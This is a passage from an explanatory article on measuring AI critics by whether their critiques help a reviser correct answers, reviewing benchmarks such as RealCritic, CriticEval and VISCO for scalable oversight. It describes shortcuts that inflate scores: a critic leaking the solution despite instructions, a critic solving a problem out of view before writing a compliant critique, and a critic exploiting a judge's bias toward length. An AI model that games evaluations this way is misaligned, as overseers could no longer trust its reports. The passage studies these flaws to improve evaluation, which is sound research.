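More problems do not help when the checker is wrong in a consistent way. Suppose the true share of right revisions is t, and the checker accepts a share α of the wrong ones and rejects a share β of the right ones. The measured share is then

t(1 − β) + (1 − t)α.

With α = 0.10 and β = 0.05, two critics whose true scores are 60% and 50% would have measured scores of 61% and 52.5%. The gap shrinks, but their ranking stays the same. The ranking can change if α and β differ between critics, for example because one critic encourages revisions that the checker tends to accept.

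**Answer keys** check only the final answer, so they pass right answers reached by wrong reasoning. One example from Tang and colleagues asks how many digits follow the decimal point in 1/2¹⁰. A very small model correctly answers 10, but its explanation is nonsense: it says to multiply "the base by the number of digits in the base". A critic that approves this solution gets full marks. A critic that points out the nonsense gets the same marks if the reviser keeps the answer 10, and none if the reviser changes it to a wrong answer. Tang and colleagues chose such solutions so that critics would find and fix the flaws, but their score doesn't measure whether a critic did.

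A reviser is also more likely to match the answer key by luck when there are few possible answers. On a question with four options, a reviser told only that its choice was wrong can guess among the other three and be right a third of the time. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) similarly point out in *EnGRICH* that a model can easily pick the better of two responses by chance, but is unlikely to reach a correct solution in mathematics or coding that way. For questions with open answers, scoring also requires deciding whether two expressions mean the same thing. Yu and colleagues use a language model for this, so even their scoring against an answer key depends partly on a judge.

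**Tests** check how a program behaves only on the cases they include, so a faulty program can pass. Faulty tests can also reject a good program. Xie and colleagues discarded more than a quarter of the 26,443 problems in their training set, some because the tests were malformed and others because of contamination. Programs can also fail by running out of time. On LiveCodeBench, this happened to 10.5% of the initial programs and 16.6% of those revised with the trained critic's help. Some of those slower programs may have been logically correct, and failing them is a mistake only if speed wasn't part of the task. Tests usually don't measure readability, although some check whether a revision addresses a particular code review comment.

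**Judge models** can compare answers of almost any kind, but they have biases that have little to do with quality. Judging each pair in both orders largely cancels position bias, since a judge that always picks the first text then gives each answer one win and one loss. Judges also tend to favour longer answers, which swapping the order doesn't fix. This matters because critiques often ask for additions, so a critic could raise its score just by making answers longer. *RefineBench* (2025) evaluates revisions with checklists, which give the judge narrower questions and perhaps leave less room for such biases.

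To check whether their scores depended on the choice of judge, Kim and colleagues had gpt-oss-120B and Claude Opus 4.8 score the same critiques and revisions, four for each of 200 prompts. For 89.5% of prompts, the judges had at least one top-scoring candidate in common. Ties inflate that figure, because either judge could put several candidates in joint first place. When both judges had a preference between two candidates, they agreed 77.9% of the time, versus 50% expected from guessing. This is good enough for averages but leaves a lot of doubt about any one comparison.

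**People** can notice problems that no key or test covers, but they are slow and disagree with each other. In a study by Kim and colleagues, three university students compared three pairs of systems on 50 prompts, making 450 judgements in total. In each comparison, most decisions favoured the system that the automatic evaluation had ranked higher. This suggests that the automatic evaluation can detect large differences between systems, but the students judged the finished work of trained models, not the effect of individual critiques. People may also miss errors in difficult work, which was the reason for wanting critics.

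### What if nobody can check the revision?

The main objection to closed-loop scoring as a tool for oversight is that it needs a checker that can evaluate the work, whereas oversight needs critiques of work that people cannot evaluate reliably. The scores are therefore most trustworthy on tasks where critiques are least needed. If developers have an answer key or a thorough test suite, they could generate many answers and keep one that passes, without using a critic. A critic could be far more valuable when there is no checker, but then nobody could tell whether its advice had led to a correct answer.

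Despite this objection, critiques can still be useful on checkable tasks, because knowing that an answer is wrong doesn't tell you how to fix it. When Xie and colleagues gave a model the raw results of running its programs, the share of correct programs rose from 7.9% to 9.0%. When the model first wrote a critique based on those results, the share rose to 11.8%. But the critic in that experiment had the test results, which it would lack in the cases that oversight is about.

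One reply is to calibrate critics on tasks that can be checked, then use them on tasks that can't. Xi and colleagues present their work as a step towards scalable oversight of this kind. Their critic needs an answer key during training but not in use. They report a gain of 9.02% on the kinds of task it had trained on and 5.70% on others, so a good part of the skill seems to carry over. Xie and colleagues tried their programming critic on JudgeBench, where it picked the better of two answers on subjects including general knowledge and mathematics. It was right 64.3% of the time, clearly better than guessing, but this tests only its verdicts, not whether its critiques help anyone revise.

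In both cases the researchers could measure the transfer only because the new tasks also had known answers. Moving from one checkable subject to another is a smaller step than moving to work that nobody can check. The reply has to assume that errors in such work are similar enough for the same critic to find them, that revisers will use its critiques equally well, and that the critic performs as well when nobody can grade the outcome.

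There is slightly better evidence that a critic can help a model more capable than itself, which is also part of the oversight problem. Xie and colleagues' critic was weaker than GPT-4o, but on the competition problems its critiques raised GPT-4o's share of correct programs from 20.6% to 23.0%, while GPT-4o's own critiques raised it only to 21.0%. On LiveCodeBench, however, GPT-4o did better with its own critiques.

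The other reply is to use judges where there is no answer key, as Yu and colleagues do for dialogue and summaries and Kim and colleagues do for stories and research reports. This assumes that a judge can recognise a better answer even when it could not have found the fault in the original. That is plausible for stories, where quality depends largely on readers' preferences, but less so for factual or technical work. In one example from Kim and colleagues, a critic asked for named recent studies in a report on quantum computing. The reviser added them, but its claims about them were still poorly supported. A judge that does not look up the references could easily take the revision for an improvement, and a second judge might agree for the same reason.

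## What a correction rate must be compared with

A benchmark might report that 65% of answers were correct after a reviser read a critic's critiques. The critiques may have helped the reviser fix many wrong answers, most answers may have been correct already, or the reviser might have done as well without any critique. To judge whether the critiques helped, we need to know how many answers were correct at the start and how well the same models do by other means.

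### Fixes, breaks and the starting point

Recall that the share of right answers after one round of revision depends on p, the share that was right before it:

score = p(1 − break rate) + (1 − p)(fix rate).

The first term counts the right answers that survive revision, and the second counts the wrong answers that revision repairs.

Take an invented case with 100 initial answers, 50 of them right, and two critics that share a reviser. With the first critic's critiques, the reviser fixes 20 wrong answers and breaks 5 right ones. With the second critic's, it fixes 30 and breaks 15. Both critics score 65:

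0.5 × (1 − 0.10) + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.65

0.5 × (1 − 0.30) + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.65

A critic that approves everything scores 50, provided that the reviser leaves approved answers alone. Both critics therefore beat this baseline by 15 points, but the second caused the reviser to make three times as many correct answers wrong.

The tie also depends on the mixture of answers. If the fix and break rates stay the same while the share of right initial answers changes, the scores separate:

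| Initial answers that were right | Approve everything | First critic | Second critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| 20% | 20 | 50 | 62 |
| 50% | 50 | 65 | 65 |
| 80% | 80 | 80 | 68 |

Subtracting p from the score gives the gain over leaving every answer alone:

gain = (1 − p)(fix rate) − p(break rate)

The gain is positive only if the fix rate divided by the break rate is greater than p/(1 − p). That threshold is 1 when half the answers are right, 4 when 80% are right and 9 when 90% are right. A critic for a strong model, whose answers are mostly right, therefore needs a very low break rate to produce a gain.

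In *DeepCritic*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a critic with 7 billion parameters to check mathematical solutions step by step, and had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct revise the solutions that a critic judged wrong. On 500 competition problems, 74% of the initial solutions were right. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also wrote the critiques, 0.8% of all the solutions went from wrong to right and 2.6% went from right to wrong, so accuracy fell to 72.2%. The fix rate was 0.8/26, or 3.1%, and the break rate was 2.6/74, or 3.5%. The two rates were nearly equal, but breaks outnumbered fixes because almost three times as many initial solutions were right as wrong. With the trained critic, the fix rate was 17.7% and the break rate was 1.9%, and accuracy rose to 77.2%.

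Fixes and breaks also determine how precise the gain is. If F answers out of n go from wrong to right and K go from right to wrong, the standard error of the gain is

√(F + K − (F − K)²/n)/n.

For the two invented critics, this gives standard errors of 4.8 and 6.5 points. Their scores are equal, but the second critic's gain is less certain because it fixed more answers and also broke more. Yang and colleagues' trained critic fixed 23 solutions and broke 7, a gain of 3.2 points with a standard error of 1.1.

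*CriticGen* reports that its trained model improved 73.17% of answers and left 93.28% no worse, so about 7% got worse. A model that returned every answer unchanged would score 100% on the second measure, so that figure means little without the first. The judge scored each answer on one criterion at a time, so an answer that was no worse on clarity could still have become less accurate.

### Test sets with only wrong answers

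Some test sets contain only wrong initial answers. In that case p is 0, the score equals the fix rate, and a critic that approves everything scores 0. Such a set measures repairs cleanly but can't measure the break rate, so a critic that condemns every answer isn't penalized. The second invented critic beats the first by 60 to 40 on such a set, although its critiques would do more harm than good on a set where 80% of the initial answers were right.

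Tang and colleagues built a mixed set and a wrong-only set, and the three models they tested on both ranked in opposite orders. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was first on the wrong-only set and last on the mixed one, while Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct was the reverse. If each model's fix rate was the same on both sets, the formula implies that Llama turned about 30% of right answers into wrong ones and Qwen about 20%. These estimates are rough because the two sets contain different answers, but such a difference would explain the reversal.

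Starting from 0% can also exaggerate what critiques achieve. Models answer with some randomness, so they sometimes fail problems they can solve. If a model solves a problem 60% of the time, a second attempt has a 60% chance of succeeding even when the first one failed. A test set made from a model's own failures can therefore show a large improvement when the same model tries again without a critique. The effect is small on problems that the model almost never solves.

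### Solving the problem afresh

A reviser might do better if it never saw the initial answer. One can test this by giving it only the problem and comparing its accuracy with the closed-loop score. This matters most when the reviser is stronger than the model that wrote the initial answers. Suppose half of the initial answers are correct, and the reviser can solve 70% of the problems by itself. A closed-loop score of 65% is then 15 points higher than the accuracy of the initial answers, but five points lower than the reviser's accuracy without them.

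In Tang and colleagues' results, four of the six models did better solving problems from scratch than correcting other models' answers, though for one of them the difference was only 0.2 points. Their critiques may still have been useful. The models had to keep every step before the first error, so a corrected solution could be stuck with a clumsy method. For all but one model, the critique and correction together also had to fit within 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the same limit as for a solution alone.

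A reviser that ignores critiques and solves every problem from scratch could look as if it were using them successfully. If it is right 65% of the time regardless of the initial answer, it fixes 65% of wrong answers and breaks 35% of right ones. On a set where half the initial answers are right, it scores 65%, the same as with either of the two invented critics. The second critic's figures are suspiciously close to this pattern. With its critiques, 70% of the initially right answers and 60% of the initially wrong ones end up right, so the outcome hardly depends on the initial answer. With the first critic, the shares are 90% and 40%.

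In practice the pattern is harder to spot, because wrong initial answers tend to come from harder problems, and a reviser that ignored the initial answers would still do worse on those problems. Running the reviser on the problems alone is safer than guessing from its fix and break rates whether it ignores the initial answers.

Beating this baseline does not prove that the critique helped either. The initial answer is itself useful to the reviser, especially when it is right or nearly right, and the reviser may improve it without any critique.

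### Resampling at equal cost

Critique and revision take computation that could have gone into more attempts at the problem. Suppose an attempt, a critique and a revision all cost about the same. One round of critique and revision then costs as much as two extra attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability q, the chance that at least one of three independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)³,

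which is 66% for q = 0.3. This is the relevant figure when tests can pick out a successful attempt. The same tests would protect right answers from revision, so critique would bring the chance of success to q + (1 − q)(fix rate). The fix rate would have to be at least 51% to match resampling.

This calculation overestimates the benefit of resampling when problems differ in difficulty, because extra attempts add little on problems that the model nearly always or almost never solves. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether critique or resampling works better.

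*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) was an early paper to compare repair with independent sampling at the same budget. In the main setting, a single model wrote programs, wrote feedback on them and repaired them. The researchers divided the pass rate with repair by the pass rate of independent sampling, so a value above 1 favoured repair. In tests of models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, repair was not always better, especially at small budgets. Repair did better when the initial programs were diverse, but the researchers found it hard to predict when it would beat independent sampling.

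Newer models seem to make better use of repair. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) compared repair with resampling for four models on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. Repair matched or beat resampling for every model except the smallest (8 billion parameters). It also used 11% to 54% fewer tokens. For weaker models, the paper suggests repairing errors that are easy to diagnose and resampling when a program runs but gives the wrong result. These results are for repair as a whole, so they do not show how much a written critique adds.

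Many problems have no tests that can pick out the best attempt. One alternative is to take a majority vote among the final answers. *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) compares voting with and without refinement. Its method samples eight solutions and puts each through four rounds of refinement. In each round, the same model continues or rewrites the solution, critiques it and corrects it. The method then selects the most common final answer.

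With Qwen2.5-1.5B on 500 competition problems, a vote among eight unrefined solutions was right 29.4% of the time, compared with 58.0% after refinement. But each refined solution takes 13 generations (the original plus three in each of four rounds), so voting among eight of them takes 104 generations, compared with eight for the unrefined vote. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they matched the number of samples and not the total computation. They report the accuracy gained per unit of extra computation, but this doesn't show how accurate the unrefined vote would be with the same total computation.

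There is reason to expect little from more voting, because further samples mostly repeat the same ideas. On a set of difficult competition problems, the average number of distinct lines of reasoning rose only from about 1.2 with two samples to 2.5 with 32. Refinement would therefore plausibly beat voting when both use the same amount of compute, but that comparison still needs to be run.

The most informative result comes from a version in which the model rewrites and corrects each solution without a written critique. This version scored 55.6%, keeping 26.2 of the 28.6 points that refinement added to the ordinary vote. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a stronger model, scored 79.0% with the ordinary vote, 80.4% with refinement but no critique, and 81.6% with the full method. Its critiques therefore account for 1.2 of the 2.6 points added, a larger share of a much smaller gain. These estimates may overstate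 the critiques' contribution, because the version without them used only nine generations per solution.

### Revising without a proper critique

Bilal and colleagues removed the critique and kept the revision, which shows what a second pass achieves by itself. But a critique could also help for reasons unrelated to its specific content. Any request for improvement might make the reviser more careful, and a long list of suggestions might lead it to write more. Two other controls test for these effects. A generic critique gives the same broad advice about every answer, and a shuffled critique is one that the critic wrote about a different answer.

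Kim and colleagues ran all three controls on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks with answers scored by a judge model. Every condition used Qwen3-8B as the reviser, with the same tasks, initial answers, revision prompt and sampling settings. The initial answers scored 72.33 on average. In the matched condition, the reviser received each answer with the critique that the researchers' trained critic wrote for it.

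| What the reviser received | Score after revision | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No critique, only a request to improve the answer | 73.30 | 0.97 |
| A generic critique asking for correctness, clarity, relevance and overall quality | 73.34 | 1.01 |
| A critique of another answer by the same critic | 72.88 | 0.55 |
| The matched critique | 75.11 | 2.78 |

The matched critiques contributed less than the raw gain of 2.78, because the generic critique also produced a gain of 1.01. The remaining 1.77 points are the best estimate of the value of criticism that fits the answer. Repeated runs elsewhere in the same paper gave WritingBench averages with standard deviations of about 0.1, so the 1.77-point difference is unlikely to be noise, though the 0.04-point difference between no critique and a generic one could easily be.

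The shuffled critiques did worse than no critique, presumably because the reviser acted on some of their irrelevant advice. They are a poor baseline on their own because the 2.23-point difference between matched and shuffled critiques combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. Kim and colleagues sensibly compare the matched critiques with the strongest control.

Subtracting the gain from the control, a generic critique, can change how critics compare. With the same reviser, an untrained critic with about 120 billion parameters produced a raw gain of 1.49, a little over half the trained critic's. After subtracting the control, its gain was 0.48, about a quarter of the trained critic's 1.77.

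Matched critiques probably helped more in this experiment than they usually would, because Kim and colleagues had trained the critic for this particular reviser. The controls also don't rule out that the judge preferred longer revisions, and the no-critique condition used less computation.

An experiment that used critiques only during training provides similar evidence. Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, trained a small model to produce a larger model's improved answers from flawed answers and critiques. They tested the small model on problems alone. For about 10,000 training problems, they kept the flawed and improved answers the same and changed only the critiques. Each result is the average of three training runs.

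| Critiques used in training | MATH-500 | AMC23 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the answer in question | 55.5% | 31.7% | 12.2% |
| The same generic text every time | 54.0% | 26.7% | 7.8% |
| About unrelated problems | 53.3% | 18.3% | 6.7% |

Matched critiques came first, the generic text second and unrelated critiques last, as in the writing experiment. AMC23 and AIME24 are small sets of competition problems, where one or two more correct answers can move the percentage by several points, so the large differences there may reflect only a few problems. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, matched critiques beat the generic text by only 1.5 points. The agreement with Kim and colleagues is encouraging, but this experiment tested critiques as training material, not what a reviser can do with one.

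When answers are either right or wrong, another useful control would be to give the reviser only the critic's verdict, with a fixed instruction to try again if the critic judged the answer wrong. This would show how much the verdict alone helps. Any further gain from the full critique would come from its explanation or from a solution the critic included. A shuffled critique cannot separate these effects because it often has the wrong verdict as well as the wrong explanation.

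### Answer leakage

None of the controls so far can detect a critique that contains the solution. Here is an invented critique of the lawn-mowing answer:

> The solution is incorrect. The total should be 10.

A reviser can copy the answer, 10, from the critique and get full marks without learning anything about the half-lawns, a problem called answer leakage. The critique would score higher than no critique, a generic critique or a shuffled one, because the 10 is only useful for its own problem. A large difference between matched and shuffled critiques shows that the critiques contain something specific to each problem, but this could be the solution rather than criticism.

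Yang and colleagues found leakage when they compared their critic with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model of similar size that reasons at length before answering. They had told every critic to stop at the first wrong step, but this one often continued to the end of the solution and produced the correct answer, which then reached the reviser as part of the critique. With its critiques, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on the 500 competition problems rose from 74.0% to 80.0%, compared with 77.2% with critiques from the critic they had trained.

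Yet the trained critic was better at finding errors. On six sets of solutions with labeled first errors, it averaged 67.1 on a measure that combines accuracy on wrong and right solutions, while the DeepSeek model averaged 63.4. Leakage is a plausible explanation for why the DeepSeek model's critiques still led to better corrections, and Yang and colleagues report its correction results separately for this reason. Its lead in corrections was 14 problems out of 500, which shrank to seven when a reviser with 72 billion parameters used the critiques.

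Tang and colleagues anticipated a related shortcut, in which a critic solves the problem itself instead of working from the errors in the initial answer. They wrote instructions for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to flag critics that solve the problem before writing the critique, and critics that identify an error but supply their own solution instead of correcting it. Expert annotators also reviewed 100 critiques and found that 98 complied with the required format. Tang and colleagues concluded that models generally followed the instructions and left the check out of their benchmark's regular procedure.

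The 98% compliance rate is reassuring about the format, but it doesn't show whether the scores reflect criticism. With only 100 critiques, the true rate of violations could be as high as 7%, and it could vary between models. Agreement between the annotators and the checking model would be better evidence that the automatic check works than the compliance rate is. A critic could also work out the answer before writing anything visible, then produce a critique in the proper order. This is a particular concern with reasoning models such as o1-mini, whose full reasoning users cannot see.

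A critic that makes its own corrections, as in this benchmark, doesn't need to leak a solution to itself. Leakage is a clearer fault when a separate reviser makes the correction, as in the experiment by Yang and colleagues.

#### Ways to reduce leakage

The easiest remedy is to tell the critic not to give solutions. Kim and colleagues tell their critics to be specific but not to rewrite the response, and Yang and colleagues' instruction to stop at the first error had a similar effect on critics that followed it. The DeepSeek model shows that such instructions may not be enough. Forbidding solutions can also make critiques less useful, since the clearest way to explain a mistaken calculation is often to give the correct one.

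Masking removes the final answer from the critique before the reviser sees it. In the example above, the reviser would read only that the total is wrong. But a critique can reveal the solution without stating the final answer. The first invented critique of the lawn-mowing answer never mentions 10, yet it leaves the reviser only an addition to do. Masking every useful intermediate result would remove much of the criticism along with the leakage.

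Detection uses a text search or a judge model to look for a solution in the unaltered critique. Searching for the correct answer takes little compute but is crude. If the answer is 10, that number may appear in a critique for some other reason, and a critique that approves a right answer will often repeat it. The search would also miss critiques that supply a wrong solution. Excluding only critiques that leak the correct answer would remove many successful revisions but keep the failures caused by wrong leaks, so the score would be too low. A fair check has to look for any proposed final answer, and it is safer to report results with and without the flagged critiques than to drop them silently.

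It would also help to measure the effect of the leaked answer by giving the reviser the critic's final answer alone, the critique with that answer removed, or the full critique. If the answer alone works as well as the full critique, the criticism has added nothing measurable. If the critique still helps with the answer removed, at least part of its value doesn't depend on the reviser copying that answer.

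#### Is leakage a fault?

Arguably, a critic should not be penalized for giving the correct solution, because a critique is meant to improve the answer and a correct solution does that very effectively. Programmers who review code often write out the corrected line, and their colleagues are glad to have it. If a system will always use the same critic and reviser, and its users only want right answers, the full closed-loop score measures what they care about.

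The counterargument is that the score then measures the critic's ability to solve problems, which is easier to test by asking it to solve them, without an initial answer, a critique or a reviser. A good score is also weak evidence of how the critic will perform on problems it cannot solve, where it might still notice an inconsistency or a false step. These problems matter for oversight because the critic may be weaker than the model it checks.

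A critique that gives only an answer is also less useful to a person than to a benchmark. The benchmark's answer key confirms that 10 is right, but a person without the key sees one model's answer of 9 and another's of 10, with no reason to prefer either. If the critique explains that the half-lawns add up, that person can check the explanation.

Leakage is therefore a fault when the correction rate is used to measure criticism, but not necessarily when it is used to evaluate a system for producing answers. Because the same rate can be used for either purpose, researchers who want to credit the critique need to show that its advantage remains when the reviser cannot simply copy the solution.

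## Benchmarks on problems with known answers

In early 2024, researchers began adding correction to benchmarks for critics, using problems with an answer key or a test suite. At first, they measured correction as a separate skill alongside critique. About a year later, a benchmark began using correction to score the critique itself.

### Correction as a separate skill

The first benchmark called CriticBench, from *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, scored only verdicts. Lin and colleagues' benchmark of the same name also scored corrections. Each model critiqued the same stored answers, then saw each answer again with its own critique and rewrote it. Before revision, 48.4% of the answers were correct, so a model's revisions helped overall only if they raised that share.

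With worked examples in the prompt, only four of 15 models improved the answers. GPT-4 reached 70.0%, and the other three gained less than three points each. Without worked examples, only GPT-4 improved the answers.

Comparing this run with the one in which Lin and colleagues had the models revise only wrong answers gives rough fix and break rates. The comparison assumes that each model revised the wrong answers the same way both times. By this estimate, GPT-4 fixed 51% of wrong answers and broke 10% of right ones, while GPT-3.5 fixed 25% and broke 21%. The average model fixed 13% and broke 18%, and revising lowered its accuracy overall.

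Seeing someone else's answer seems to have hurt even the better models. Six models could solve more than 48.4% of the questions from scratch, and all six did worse when correcting. GPT-3.5 fell from 62.7% to 51.2%. Even when it revised only the wrong answers, so that it couldn't spoil any right ones, it reached only 61.2%. The effect depended on the task. Models improved the stored programs whenever they could write better ones themselves, but on detailed tasks such as counting objects, even models whose own answers were much better than the stored ones corrected few of them.

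A low score on this test could mean a bad critique or a bad revision. CriticEval separates the two by giving every model the same expert-corrected reference critiques, so that only the reviser changes. It uses answer keys and tests to check revisions in mathematics and code. For the other five tasks, such as translation and summarization, GPT-4 rates the revisions against a reference.

Scoring critique and revision separately is useful because it shows that GPT-3.5 was a much worse critic than GPT-4 but only a slightly worse reviser. Averaged over all nine tasks, GPT-3.5's critiques scored 5.21 out of ten and GPT-4's scored 7.84. When both models revised with the same good critiques, GPT-3.5's revisions scored 7.55 on the five text tasks and GPT-4's scored 7.69. On mathematics and code, GPT-3.5 got 64.0% right and GPT-4 got 69.7%.

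Lan and colleagues then varied the critique. These are averages over the models they tested:

| Critique the reviser received | Mathematics and code: right after revision | Text tasks: score out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected by human experts | 43.7% | 7.12 |
| Written by the reviser itself | 13.0% | 5.48 |
| None | 14.4% | 5.16 |

Models' own critiques helped slightly on the text tasks but gave slightly worse results than no critique on mathematics and code. The expert-corrected critiques look far better, but Lan and colleagues had given GPT-4 the right answers when it drafted the critiques of mathematics and code. Some of those critiques may therefore contain the solution, so the 29-point advantage over no critique is probably an overestimate of what criticism can achieve.

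Lan and colleagues came closest to closed-loop scoring when they checked their own ratings of critiques. InternLM2-20B and Llama-2-70B each revised the same answers using critiques from both models. InternLM2's critiques had the higher ratings, and they also led to more right answers with both revisers (10.3% against 7.2% when InternLM2 revised, and 12.5% against 5.3% when Llama-2 did). Llama-2 did better with InternLM2's critiques than with its own, which is reassuring. But the test compares only two critics, and Lan and colleagues used it to support their ratings, not to replace them.

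In *VISCO*, Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested the same skills on questions about images. They collected 1,645 answers, 502 of them wrong, from seven models that can read both text and images. Three computer science students marked each step of the faulty answers as right or wrong and explained the errors. The models under test then revised the answers using the students' critiques and, separately, their own.

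Their score, the "correction gain", is the fix rate minus the break rate. A model that changes nothing scores zero, and one that changes answers at random can't score well. But the score weights the two rates equally, although the set has more than twice as many right answers as wrong ones. A model that fixes 20% of the wrong answers (about 100) and breaks 10% of the right ones (about 114) has a correction gain of 10 points, even though its accuracy has gone down.

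| Model | Gain with the students' critiques | Gain with its own critiques |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.2 | 28.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.7 | 25.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.0 | 24.9 |
| InternVL2-76B | 72.7 | 11.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 33.4 | −10.2 |

Eight of the 18 general-purpose open models had a negative gain with their own critiques, but all 18 had a positive gain with the students'. Wu and colleagues conclude that writing the critique is the bottleneck, and that the models can revise well enough once they have a good one. This agrees with CriticEval, though leakage is a concern here too. A student who explains that a model misread a number in a picture will often give the correct number, and on a yes-or-no question a correct verdict reveals the answer.

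They also ran something close to the verdict-only control described in the previous section, by varying how much of each critique the reviser saw. Step labels and explanations from the students' critiques consistently improved the corrections beyond what the verdicts alone achieved. The extra detail in the models' own critiques did not reliably help and sometimes did harm, so the models' explanations were often not good enough to be useful.

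One cause was that the models tended to accept whatever an answer claimed about the image. Wu and colleagues therefore had the critic turn each step into questions and answer them from the image before writing its critique. Gemini's gain with its own critiques rose from 24.9 to 36.4, and GPT-4o's from 28.8 to 34.9. The better critiques probably explain the improvement, since each model's way of revising hadn't changed.

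This already supports judging critiques by the corrections they lead to. However, all three benchmarks scored critiques separately from corrections, and VISCO's critique score combined verdicts, step labels and explanations.

### Using correction to score the critic

RealCritic, released by Tang and colleagues in January 2025, uses a procedure much like Lin's but doesn't grade the critique separately. The critic's score is the share of answers that are right after correction. Tang and colleagues dropped the separate grade because their audit found that many critiques with right verdicts were poor.

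They began with 20 existing datasets and kept eight that cover a range of difficulty and have clear final answers. Five contain mathematics problems with open answers:

- GSM8K, school-level word problems
- MATH, competition problems
- College Math
- Minerva Math
- OlympiadBench, olympiad-level problems

The other three datasets are multiple-choice. ARC-Challenge and MMLU-STEM cover science and related subjects, and GPQA-diamond is a set of very hard science questions. Sampling up to 300 questions from each of the eight datasets and discarding unsuitable ones left 2,093 questions. The initial answer is right for 1,044 of them and wrong for 1,049. The overall score is a plain average over the eight datasets, so a question from GPQA (190 questions) counts for more than one from MMLU-STEM (292).

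Because the wrong answers come from the strongest model that failed and the right ones from the weakest that succeeded, the wrong answers tend to be detailed and polished, while the right ones are often muddled. A critic that judged answers by their polish would therefore do worse than chance.

It is less clear that polished wrong answers are harder to fix. In CriticEval, the best answers most often had subtle errors, and critics found them the hardest to critique. But revisers with a good critique got 45.2% of the best answers right, about the same as the worst (46.0%). They did worst on middling answers (40.6%), where errors were more often complex.

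The choice of answers also means that some critics probably critiqued their own mistakes, although the test was meant to use other models' answers. Tang and colleagues favored the strongest models' failures when choosing answers. The models that supplied the answers included the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and the large Llama 3.1, and the critics tested included models from both families.

RealCritic has three modes. In self-critique, a model answers the questions and then critiques and corrects its own answers. In cross-critique, it works on the stored answers. The third mode repeats either one for several rounds. These are the averages for a single round:

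| Model | Solving from scratch | After self-critique | Change | Cross-critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 59.3 | 62.6 | +3.3 | 65.6 |
| Mistral-Large | 58.9 | 57.1 | −1.8 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 67.6 | 62.5 | −5.1 | 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0 | 61.0 | −2.9 | 57.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 56.0 | 51.7 | −4.3 | 55.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58.6 | 54.1 | −4.6 | 55.1 |

o1-mini was the only model trained to reason at length before answering. It had the best cross-critique score and was the only one to improve its own answers. The 10.5-point lead over GPT-4o in cross-critique is much too large to be chance, given that the standard error of each score is about one point.

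All six models beat 50, the score for approving everything. But four of them would have scored higher by ignoring the stored answers and solving the problems themselves. The difference was largest for Qwen2.5-Math-72B, at almost nine points. The best problem solver of the six ranked third as a critic by this measure.

### The gains come from the easier questions

The cross-critique averages combine very different results across datasets. On ARC, GSM8K and MATH, every model scored between 15 and 44 points above 50. On the five harder datasets, only o1-mini averaged above 50, by 2.2 points. The other five models averaged between 1.3 points (Mistral-Large) and 8.8 points (GPT-4o) below 50, so they would have done better on those datasets by accepting every answer.

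One would expect this pattern if the score depended heavily on the ability to solve the problems. All six models can solve about nine in ten GSM8K problems from scratch, so they can replace a wrong answer without learning much from its mistakes. None of them can solve half of the OlympiadBench problems, so they can fix few wrong answers there and could make many correct ones wrong.

Tang and colleagues also tested three of the models on stored answers that were all wrong. Llama-3.1-70B fixed 41.5%, Qwen2.5-72B 39.7% and Qwen2.5-Math-72B 37.5%. The split was even clearer here, with fix rates of 74% to 85% on GSM8K and under 20% on OlympiadBench and Minerva Math. On GPQA, the models fixed only 16% to 22%. A reviser that knew each answer was wrong and guessed randomly among the other three options would fix 33%. The models did worse, so they must have approved many wrong answers, replaced them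 with other wrong ones more often than random guessing would, or written corrections in a form the checker could not match to an option.

The fix and break figures for the main test appear to be percentages of all answers. The 25.85% that o1-mini fixed on ARC in self-critique corresponds to 68 of the 263 questions. In cross-critique, models fixed 30% to 45% of all answers on ARC and GSM8K. Only half of the answers were wrong, so the models fixed 60% to 90% of the wrong ones. On GPQA and MMLU-STEM, they changed 15% to 30% of all answers from right to wrong, which is 30% to 60% of the right ones.

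In self-critique, most models fixed less than 5% of their answers, and Tang and colleagues report that the share changed from right to wrong often exceeded 10%. Losses that large could have occurred almost only on GPQA and MMLU-STEM, because net changes on the other benchmarks were small and the models fixed too few answers to offset many losses.

Further rounds did not help much. In the follow-up instruction, the model was asked whether it was sure about its critique and told to analyse the answer again without copying. Llama, Mistral-Large and Qwen2.5-Math got steadily worse with each round, and Qwen2.5-72B stayed about level. GPT-4o improved at first in cross-critique but declined in self-critique. Only o1-mini stayed well above its starting point, and most of its gain came in the early rounds. The wording may have contributed to the declines, since "are you sure" might suggest to a model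 that its critique was wrong.

### Answer format may explain part of the results

Some of the self-critique results are hard to believe as they stand. Qwen2.5-Math-72B answered 86.3% of the MMLU-STEM questions correctly, then scored 50.7% after reviewing its own answers. The drop means it changed at least 41% of its correct answers to wrong ones. On ARC, which is also multiple-choice, its score fell only from 94.3% to 93.5%.

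Tang and colleagues suggest that self-critique is harder in specialised subjects. That may be part of the reason, but the instructions may also contribute. They describe every item as a "math problem" and ask for a final answer without saying that it should be the letter of an option. A model that follows them may give the right number or formula, which a simple checker would mark wrong. This would matter less for ARC if its options are mostly short phrases that a model is unlikely to reach by calculation. This explanation is only an inference, and confirming it would require reading the models' answers.

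o1-mini's results are suspicious for the opposite reason. Its scores from scratch were oddly low on two datasets. It got 68.1% on ARC, where the other models got 87% to 94%, and 20.1% on College Math, where they got 40% to 46%. Yet it beat GPT-4o on MATH and by a wide margin on OlympiadBench, so it can hardly have been that bad at college mathematics. After self-critique it scored 87.5% on ARC and 44.1% on College Math, much like the others.

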